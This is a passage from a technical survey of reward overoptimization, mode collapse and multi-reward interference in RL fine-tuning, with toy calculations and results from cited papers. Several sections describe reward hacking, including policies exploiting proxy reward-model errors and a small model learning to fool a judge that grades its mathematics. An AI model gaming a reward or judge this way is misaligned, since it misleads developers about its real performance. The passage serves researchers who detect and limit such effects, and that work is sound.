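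The gold model is also a learned model, similar in design to the proxies, and all the experiments used one set of prompts. The laws therefore describe how the gold model's score changes when the optimization target is a proxy trained on its labels. They do not cover the gap between the gold model and what people want.

### A rise and fall without a learned reward

A toy case with no real model in it produces the same kind of curve exactly. Let z be the length of an answer, scaled to have a standard normal distribution under the reference model. The proxy is z and the goal is z − z²/4, so answers improve until they are two standard deviations longer than average and then get worse. Among the reference model's answers, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.94, and an audit of ordinary samples would find little wrong.

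To apply pressure, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(μz) and rescale. This is called tilting, and it is the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective with a penalty coefficient of 1/μ. It moves the mean of z from 0 to μ and leaves the variance at 1. The average of z² rises from 1 to 1 + μ², so

KL = μ²/2

gain in the goal = μ − μ²/4 = √2·d − d²/2

The goal peaks at d = √2, which is 2 nats, and its gain returns to zero at 8 nats. This gain follows the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues with α = √2 and β = 1/2, even though the proxy here measures length perfectly and there is no trained reward model. A rise and fall in the true reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a reward model made errors. The same pattern can appear whenever the goal stops improving with the proxy at some point beyond the range of ordinary outputs.

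In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus independent normal noise. To keep the numbers comparable, we give the goal and the noise a variance of 1/2 each, so the proxy again has a variance of 1. The goal then gains half as much as the proxy at any pressure.

| KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Goal gain, z − z²/4 | Goal gain, goal plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
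| 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |

Up to 2 nats, the proxy that eventually does harm looks at least as good as the noisy one. If an experiment stops there, researchers cannot distinguish the two by their final scores, and the only warning sign is the shrinking gains.

The noisy proxy is safe only because normally distributed noise rarely takes extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the goal without limit if the goal has no upper bound, the error is independent of the goal, and both have light tails, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no improvement in the goal.

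Suppose the reference model's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that one output in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 20 in average proxy reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.08 nats. If the proxy reward were standard normal, no policy could gain more than about 0.4 at the same divergence.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though they doubted that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Rewards for brevity and small file size are bounded, since neither word count nor file size can fall below zero. A reward for large file size is also bounded if the resolution is fixed. For these objectives, a small KL divergence does limit how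 much proxy reward the policy can have gained.

The toy case also shows why KL cannot compare optimizers. Best-of-16 and tilting with μ = 1.92 both have a divergence of 1.84 nats. Tilting raises the average z by 1.92 and the goal by 1.00, while best-of-16 raises z by only 1.77 but the goal by 1.16. Best-of-16 also narrows the spread of lengths, so it selects fewer of the very long answers that the goal penalizes. If training also made the answers two standard deviations more formal, and formality were independent of length and affected neither reward, the divergence would rise by another 2 nats while the proxy and the goal stayed the same. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that some changes increase KL without affecting the reward, while small, well-aimed ones can change behaviour a great deal.

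OpenAI summarizes this as "not all nats are equal". In its experiments up to 2022, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats, so it is suitable only for light optimization pressure.

### Is a KL penalty the same as stopping early?

In the toy case, each penalty coefficient selects one point on the curve, and a run that moved along the curve without a penalty could stop at the same point. Gao and colleagues found much the same in reinforcement learning. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but it also raised the proxy score at any given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their training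 settings.

Liu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". In their object-counting and sign-painting runs, the penalty preserved image quality at almost the same reward, though reaching that reward took longer. Stopping the unpenalized run sooner might also have preserved image quality, but at a lower reward.

The results probably disagree because they involve different kinds of reward. A penalty can preserve quality at full reward only if undamaged outputs can earn full reward, as they can with object counts. With a learned reward, Gao and colleagues' penalized policies obtained extra proxy score but no extra gold score, which suggests that they were exploiting the proxy's errors. The two GenEval runs in *dFlowGRPO* fit this explanation, but nobody seems to have varied the penalty for both kinds of reward while using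 the same model and training method.

More recent work shows that, even with a learned reward, the gold score depends on how a model was trained as well as on its KL from the original model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a large reward model as the gold standard. They periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, the optimum after i such resets is the same as with a single penalty i times weaker. In practice, no fixed penalty matched the resets on a plot of gold score against KL from the original model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They helped in three of four models and made almost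 no difference in the other.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets steer training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Whatever the explanation, two policies at the same KL divergence from the same starting model can differ substantially in quality, even when both come from the same family of algorithms.

A KL penalty also doesn't correct the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximizes the wrong reward, only within a smaller region. The paper also notes that several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards used no KL penalty. Nothing in the loss limits the policy's drift in those runs, so recording it matters even more.

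Early stopping needs a signal for when to stop. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a small calculation in which the proxy levels off at 1 while a hidden cost grows steadily. Stopping when the true reward no longer improved ended the run at about step 9 on average, close to the peak. Stopping when the proxy no longer improved ended it at about step 19. The later stop reduced the true reward only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.547, because this proxy flattens soon after the true reward peaks. In a run that continued to step 60, the true reward fell to 0.449. File size flattens only when the picture is nearly blank, so waiting for it to flatten would stop the run far too late.

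### From KL budgets to preference data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the laws to direct alignment, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found the same hump when win rates, judged by GPT-4, were plotted against √KL. Many runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in √KL, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, so the hump is better established than its exact formula.

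Gao and colleagues had left one question open. They saw that more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but they found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any one prompt, then a policy with a KL budget of K nats that learns from M comparisons can gain at most

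σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. If the KL divergence is at most K nats, no policy can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K), which is why √KL is the natural axis. Tilting achieves this gain for the proxy in the toy case. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

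A sensible budget therefore grows with log(pM), so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. If every response is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the bound by only about a quarter. Since p is unknown in practice, a developer can use the law to adjust a budget that already works, but not to set the first one.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from √(log M). For the two larger proxies,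 √(log M) fit significantly better than all three alternatives. The pattern also held under tilting and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the curves fit slightly less well.

These results support the predicted dependence on data, but only for selection among samples from a fixed model. The researchers trained no policy and used no human preferences. A program that counts bytes is not trained on comparisons, so it has no equivalent of M. In the toy case, the goal peaks at 2 nats no matter how precisely the length is measured.

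### What to log in a run

No single axis is enough, but an experimenter who records several can plot results against any of them later. The most important rule is to score the same rollouts with both the proxy and the true reward, or its held-out substitute, starting before the first update. Measures taken on different outputs, or only at the end, cannot show where the two scores began to diverge. *GRPO-Guard* offers a workable pattern for images. It tracked PickScore as a low-compute check while training on object counts or rendered text, then evaluated the trained models on a fuller set of quality scores.

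| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Steps, learning rate and reward queries | Cost, and comparison with runs that share the same settings |
| Share of groups with unequal rewards | Reveals how many steps taught the policy anything |
| Mean and distribution of the proxy reward | Proxy gain, ties and saturation |
| True reward or held-out measures on the same rollouts | Locates the peak and the start of the decline |
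| KL per output and per token or denoising step | Drift within one training method |
| Length of each text | Separates a change in drift from a change in length |
| Size of the gradient | Possible early warning |
| Checkpoints and random samples | Later measurements that nobody planned |

The list includes gradient size because of another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, in which a small language model learned to fool a judge that graded its mathematics. The gradient grew as the judge's scores diverged from the model's real accuracy. Gradient size is only a supplementary signal, since a policy could also settle on a wrong answer that the judge rewards steadily, and the gradient would then stay small.

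The KL estimate should come from a fixed set of prompts and an unchanged sampler. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction also helps, by sampling from the reference model and comparing the log-probabilities of those outputs under both models. This divergence increases much more when the policy stops producing outputs that used to be common. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction.

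Checkpoints at regular intervals are enough for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, because √KL then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For best-of-n, n should increase by a constant factor, as in 4, 16, 64 and 256.

A best-of-n curve also gives a useful preview without any training. Scoring a few thousand outputs from the reference model with both the proxy and the true reward covers the first 7 or 8 nats. If the true reward starts to fall in that range, it will probably fall in a training run too. If it keeps rising, the objective may still fail later, because best-of-n can select only from what the reference model already produces.

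## Detecting mode collapse and finding its cause

A policy can lose most of its variety while the training log shows nothing wrong. KL divergence responds only weakly to lost variety, and the average reward may not change at all. Detecting the collapse requires comparing outputs with one another. Explaining it requires determining whether the reward, the reference model or the training process caused it.

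### Why a score for each output cannot reveal collapse

The average reward, Σ π(y)·R(y), weights each output's score by its probability and does not measure variety. Suppose a thousand different pictures of a giraffe would each score 0.9. A policy that draws all of them equally often averages 0.9, and so does a policy that always draws the same one. A more accurate judge would not help, because each copy of a good picture would still deserve a high score. Held-out scores such as CLIPScore and ImageReward fail to detect lost variety for the same reason. FID responds to lost variety because it compares the spread of two sets of images, but it also responds to lost quality and combines both in one number.

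### Measures of variety

For n images from the same prompt, a simple measure is the average distance between pairs:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The distance d should reflect the differences people notice. Pixel differences are a poor measure of this, because shifting a striped picture slightly to one side changes most of its pixels. LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the features at several layers. DreamSim is a newer model trained to match human judgements of which images look alike.

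Calculating D both within and across prompts helps distinguish two kinds of collapse. If all tigers now look alike and all lobsters look alike, but tigers still differ from lobsters, the policy is producing one picture per prompt. If D has also fallen across prompts, the policy is using one style or background for every prompt. A reward for small files leads to the second kind, because a blank image scores best for every animal.

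Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that noisy, low-quality images can inflate a diversity score, so a large distance does not always indicate useful variety. To separate lost quality from lost variety, the experimenter can discard outputs that fail a quality check and measure D among the same number of passing outputs each time. A drop in the share that passes indicates lost quality, and a drop in D indicates lost variety.

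For text, the experimenter can count distinct solutions in a fixed number of samples, given a rule for when two solutions are the same. Counts ignore frequency, so entropy is a useful addition:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the share of outputs in category c. A policy that gives one answer 97% of the time and three others 1% each still produces four distinct answers, but its entropy is 0.17 nats, the same as for about 1.2 equally common answers. The choice of categories matters more than the formula, because a policy can vary its wording freely, and so have high entropy over tokens, while solving every problem by the same method.

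Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Suppose the reference model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the trained policy always solves one problem and never the other, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.50, averaged over the two problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this as a frequent result of training on pass/fail rewards, with pass@1 rising while pass@k for large k falls, sometimes below its starting value. However, pass@k does not measure variety among right answers, so a policy that writes the same correct proof every time has a perfect pass@k.

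### The best policy under a KL penalty

Some of the narrowing may already be part of the KL-regularized objective's optimum, which is the reference model tilted toward high rewards:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β · [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective's value J(q) for any policy q cancels the reference model and leaves

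J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖π*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore means matching a target that the reward, the reference model and β fix in advance. Dividing π* for one output by π* for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses these odds to argue that common settings define a target distribution with little variety. A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the better output's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. At β = 0.001 the factor is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their odds from the reference model at any β, so an answer that the reference model gave 15 times as often as an equally good one is still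 15 times as common in π*.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that π* gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce, and infers that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but nonzero probability is too weak a definition of variety, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in a sample.

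### File sizes rarely tie, and format checks usually do

Suppose the reward is minus the file size in units of 100 kilobytes and β is 0.001. A picture that is one kilobyte smaller than another has a reward 0.01 higher, which multiplies its odds by 22,000. The target then consists almost entirely of the smallest pictures the reference model can produce, and a policy that collapses onto them is the correct solution. A larger β widens the target but lowers the average reward.

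A format check gives every passing output the same reward. If a share A of the reference model's outputs pass, their total probability in π* is

A·e^(1/β) / (A·e^(1/β) + 1 − A)

At β = 0.04, the optimal policy's pass rate is practically 1, even if only 1% of the reference model's outputs pass, and the passing outputs keep their relative frequencies. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its failures removed. With no KL penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that always produces the same output.

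The filtered model is a convenient control because it requires no training. The experimenter samples from the reference model, discards the failures and measures the variety of what remains. If those outputs are as uniform as the trained policy's, the reference model was already narrow. If the trained policy is clearly narrower, training has removed variety that the objective would have kept. With a graded reward, the experimenter can weight the reference samples by exp(R/β) instead of discarding failures, but this stops working once a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

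### Collapse between equally good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of tied rewards by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only 1 or only 2. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The odds formula can explain a preference for 1, but it would predict total dominance only if the base model almost never produced 2. It cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, so the training process must have contributed.

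Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyze an idealized policy with a separate adjustable score for each finished output. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the odds between two outputs change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage. When two outputs have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the bigger push. Suppose two equally good outputs start at 30% and 20%, and a bad one at 50%. By the time the bad output has fallen to 1%, this equation has moved the odds between the good ones from 1.5 to nearly 5.

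Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, which is too strong when rewards are tied, because the drift becomes very slow once the bad outputs are almost gone and the advantages are close to zero. They also state that the equation holds under KL regularization, but a KL penalty adds a term to the gradient, and in the idealized setting that term eventually restores the reference odds.

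Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, use a different equation for the share w of each kind of image:

dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − average reward)

Here r_k is the average reward of kind k. Under this equation, kinds with equal average reward keep the same odds relative to each other, and one kind displaces another only if its average reward is higher. The two equations rest on different assumptions about how an update changes probabilities, and a real network follows neither exactly because its outputs share weights. The 1-or-2 runs are closer to the account of Sinha and colleagues, although random differences between batches could also have pushed the policy toward one option.

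### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Ordinary training minimizes reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the outputs of the policy π. If the policy drops half of the target distribution π*, reverse KL is only 0.7 nats. Forward KL, KL(π*‖π), is infinite for the same policy because it averages over the target's outputs, including those the policy never produces.

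However, forward and reverse KL both reach zero only at the target, so the direction should matter only when the policy cannot match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-peaked target. A single bell curve fitted with reverse KL settles on one peak, and one fitted with forward KL spreads over both, but a flexible distribution recovers both peaks in either direction. They also found that switching to a forward KL penalty did not prevent collapse in language models. This result does not quite test the theory, because they prove that maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target.

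Dymetman's version of the argument accounts for the limits of real networks. In an example with five possible outputs, three valid, one imperfect policy passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the proportions of the filtered model. Another passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. Dymetman's formulas imply that the narrow policy scores higher whenever the penalty weight β is below about 0.064. A weak penalty will not keep a network from narrowing if that is the only way it can gain those last few points of accuracy.

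Li and colleagues' remedy, DMPO, adds a loss that pulls the policy's relative preferences within each group toward proportions based on the rewards. On hard combinatorial puzzles, such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with GRPO's 40.1%. When the puzzles were pictures, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. These results are better evidence for the method than for the diagnosis, because the measure doesn't capture how varied the solutions are and the loss is a squared error, which the researchers chose over forward KL for stability.

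*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries when divergences are computed on samples from the initial policy. Those samples include kinds of output that the current policy has stopped producing, so the source of the samples may explain as much of the improvement as the divergence does.

### Outputs that stop appearing

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* makes the origin of the samples central to its account of image models. With a KL penalty, the gradient is

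E_π[ ∇ log π(y) · (R(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) ]

The second term favours outputs that have become rarer than they were, but it is averaged only over what the policy produces now. Suppose 10% of the reference model's pictures had a certain composition. If its share falls to 5%, the correction is proportional to 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035. At 0.01%, it is proportional to 0.0001 × ln 1,000, or 0.0007. The correction is then 50 times weaker, although the policy has drifted much further. Sampling adds to the problem, because a composition with a 1% share is missing from 79% of groups of 24 images.

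The paper trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore and measured variety in several ways. Recall measures how much of the original model's range the new images cover, and the Vendi score is the effective number of different images in a set. DRIFT is the paper's own method.

| Model | Reward (0 to 1) | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
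| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 44.9 |

The penalty recovered little of the lost variety, as expected if drift caused the loss. But PickScore gives almost every image a different score, so with a small β the target distribution is narrow too, and the same results could occur without drift. An object-count reward would be a better test because it gives many images the same score.

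Image models also lose variety mainly in the early denoising steps. *DiverseGRPO* found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, because those steps settle the overall layout. The usual penalty is weakest in these steps, where it could preserve the most variety, because it divides by the variance of the sampler's noise, which is largest early on.

### Experiments in which the right spread is known

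A few experiments define the correct distribution in advance, so the experimenter can measure the error directly. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a policy moves across a square and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The reward has four equal peaks, so each should get 25% of the stops. GRPO put all the stops on one peak. The paper's method, DARS, divides each reward by the density of similar outputs in the group. With DARS, the four shares were 25.4%, 25.2%, 25.8% and 23.6%.

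Nearly all stops lay in rewarded regions under both methods (99.7% and 99.8%), so checking individual outputs would have found no difference. Recall, however, was 0.03 for GRPO and 0.99 for DARS. The average reward fell from 6.96 with GRPO to 4.59 with DARS because the target distributes stops in proportion to reward, which includes the areas around each peak as well as the peak itself. A policy that matched this target perfectly would average only about 3.5.

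DARS extends Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, which divides an output's reward by the fraction of rollouts in the group that gave that exact output. If six of eight rollouts give answer A, two give answer B and all earn 1, the rewards become 1.33 for A and 4 for B. On a two-dimensional grid with a known target, this scaling cut the error to about a ninth of GRPO's, but in four dimensions the error was only 29% lower than GRPO's.

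Neither method works directly with negative rewards. If the reward is minus the file size, dividing it by a small frequency gives a rare picture a lower score. The experimenter has to add a constant first to make the rewards positive, and the choice of constant changes the target probabilities, because in both methods they are proportional to the reward.

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with four rewards. Each reward gave 1 for a correct answer within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Averaging the four gives every correct answer the same reward of 0.25. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, ordinary training on this average produced answers mostly of 400 to 1,600 characters.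 The model may already have produced mostly answers of that length before training, and equal rewards would preserve this tendency. Comparing these lengths with those of the filtered model would show whether it did.

The paper's method, ROSA, scores a group by its best answer under each reward. If seven of eight correct answers are of medium length and the eighth is short, only the short one earns credit, because removing any single medium answer would not lower the group's score. The trained policy used all four ranges and solved as many problems as the ordinary one. But ROSA requires the experimenter to list the desired kinds of answer beforehand, and a measurable difference may not be useful. For one exercise, the short answer has 196 characters. The long one has 4,245, and much of it repeats the calculation or makes general remarks about complex numbers.

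In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) set targets for the language in which Qwen3-4B solves problems. One target split the answers evenly among five languages, and another excluded two languages and gave the rest a third each. They first fine-tuned the model until its mix was roughly even. When they rewarded only correctness, it concentrated on Chinese for one set of mathematics problems and on Spanish for another. The odds formula does not predict this concentration, because from an even start it gives each language a share proportional to its accuracy. Accuracies of 90% and 80%, for example, would lead to odds of only 9 to 8.

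MaD-RL adds a reward for languages that are rarer in the group than the target requires. Kulkarni and colleagues derived a version of this reward from each of four divergences. Forward KL came closest to the target when the model only had to name one of five things, such as an ocean. When answers also had to be correct, reverse KL came closest in five of six combinations of dataset and target. This is the most direct comparison of the two KL directions so far, and it does not support the idea that reverse KL is the general cause of collapse.

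The mixtures came close to their targets, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than in runs rewarded for correctness alone. In some runs, a wanted language also fell below 2% of answers. At 2%, a group of 16 answers has a 72% chance of containing none in that language, and a group entirely in one language provides no signal about the mixture. This supports the drift account in a setting where the target was not narrow.

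### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the target is narrow because different images almost never get the same reward, the simplest change is to create ties, for example by giving every image under 40 kilobytes a reward of 1. The experiment then no longer applies pressure to shrink files below that size.

If the reference model is the narrow part, GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, can compensate. It picks the good output z in the batch that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every other good output y the reward

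R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

In the odds formula, this bonus cancels the reference model's preference, so all good outputs become equally likely in the target. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.027 offsets a preference of 15 to 1. Many of the 1-or-2 runs with MARA reached a nearly even split. In open-ended chat, the number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the penalty, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. MARA adds little computation because training with a KL penalty already uses the reference probabilities. The method is risky when the check for good outputs is loose. Most strings that contain "therefore" are gibberish, so if they all passed the check and became equally likely, the target would be mostly gibberish.

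When training itself removes variety, many researchers add a bonus for variety. An entropy bonus needs no definition of similarity, but it also rewards variety among bad outputs. With two good outputs of reward 1, a million bad ones of reward 0 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimal policy puts only 4% of its probability on the good outputs. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues point out a related flaw in bonuses that multiply an answer's reward by the share of other answers that differ from it. A policy that always gives the same right answer scores 0, while one that gives that answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise scores 0.25.

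DRIFT adds its capped diversity bonus to the reward. It also generates extra images, trains only on a closely grouped half to exclude outliers, and adds noise to the prompts' internal representation. The paper argues that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the bonuses over a full denoising run add up to the diversity of the finished image, so a distinctive image can beat one with a slightly higher reward. Because the bonus uses DreamSim, the other diversity measures are fairer tests. On recall and the Vendi score, DRIFT did barely better than a plain KL penalty, though at a much higher reward. It needs more computation to generate the extra images and compare every image with the others in its group.

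*DiverseGRPO* sorts the images for each prompt into clusters and adds a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the cluster. Among 16 images, one alone in its cluster gets a factor of 4, and each image in a cluster of 15 gets 1.03. The method also replaces the KL penalty with a constraint concentrated on the early denoising steps. Together, the two changes raised diversity by 13% to 18% at equal quality scores. The method requires computing a distance between every pair of images and tuning another weight, and a broken image that resembles nothing else in its group also gets the largest bonus.

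## Combining rewards and diagnosing interference

Adding a second reward, such as a bonus for variety, can reduce performance on the first. The same can happen when developers add a length limit to a correctness reward, or a reward for small files to a reward for object count. Developers can detect this interference by comparing the combined run with a run that omits the added reward, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause, which they need to know to choose a remedy.

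### Three causes and their control runs

Some rewards favour incompatible outputs. In *Diffusion Blend* (2025), training an image model only for small JPEG files raised its compressibility score from −0.09 to 1.52 but lowered its score on VILA, a learned measure of aesthetic quality, from 0.48 to −0.40. To test for this cause, an experimenter can train a separate policy on each reward and score every policy on both. If each policy's score falls on the reward it was not trained on, the rewards conflict. The experimenter should also check whether any of the reference model's outputs score well on both, which would mean the conflict is only partial.

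Two rewards can be compatible while one is much easier to learn. For example, a model can shorten its answers by stopping early, but it needs new skill to solve more problems. The policy then maximizes the easy reward first, often at the expense of the hard one. A weight sweep identifies this cause by repeating the run with smaller and smaller weights on the easy reward. The policy maximizes that reward at almost any weight if it is much easier, whereas each reduction should shift the result towards the other reward if the two merely conflict.

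The algorithm can also discard information when it combines the rewards. GRPO usually adds them and normalizes the total within each group, so outputs that score differently on the individual rewards can get the same advantage. The control run uses the same data, rewards and weights but normalizes each reward separately before adding. Any improvement must then come from the change in normalization.

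### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table compares GRPO's advantages with those from normalizing each reward separately, using the sample standard deviation (dividing by n − 1).

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | Separate normalization |
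|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |

Under GRPO, an output that passes both checks gets no more credit when compared with a complete failure than an output that passes only one. Normalizing each reward separately doubles the credit for passing both, because the output earns an advantage on each reward. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, adds these separately normalized advantages and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch, so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. Some of their runs failed to converge without the batch normalization.

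Separate normalization does not help when rollouts trade one reward for the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that each total 1, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). They state that GDPO gives these rollouts nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so its normalized values are the negatives of the first's and the two cancel. If some answers are right but too long and the rest are short but wrong, neither separate normalization nor normalizing the total favors either kind.

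### Correctness with a 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. They gave one reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. The average length reward stayed near its maximum throughout, so an experimenter who logged only averages would have missed this growth.

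The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult competition for school students. The last two rows come from runs that rewarded length only when the answer was also correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

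With the ordinary length reward, both methods nearly eliminated overlong responses but lowered accuracy. GDPO's 2.9-point lead over GRPO on AIME is small, since each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy, and each was ahead on two. GDPO's lead was larger for the smallest model, which scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

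The weight sweep suggests that most of the remaining loss came from the difference in difficulty. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. Normalization could explain part of this under GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying the weight after normalizing each reward, but the sweep gave much the same result.

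The conditioned length reward changed the order of learning. Short wrong answers no longer earned a reward, so correctness dipped only slightly at the start. Each reduction in the reward's weight then predictably led to more overlong responses. Some of the accuracy gain may come from more responses exceeding the length limit (12.3% instead of 0.2%). But with the same conditioned reward, GDPO had higher accuracy and fewer overlong responses than GRPO, which is the best evidence in these runs that separate normalization itself helps.

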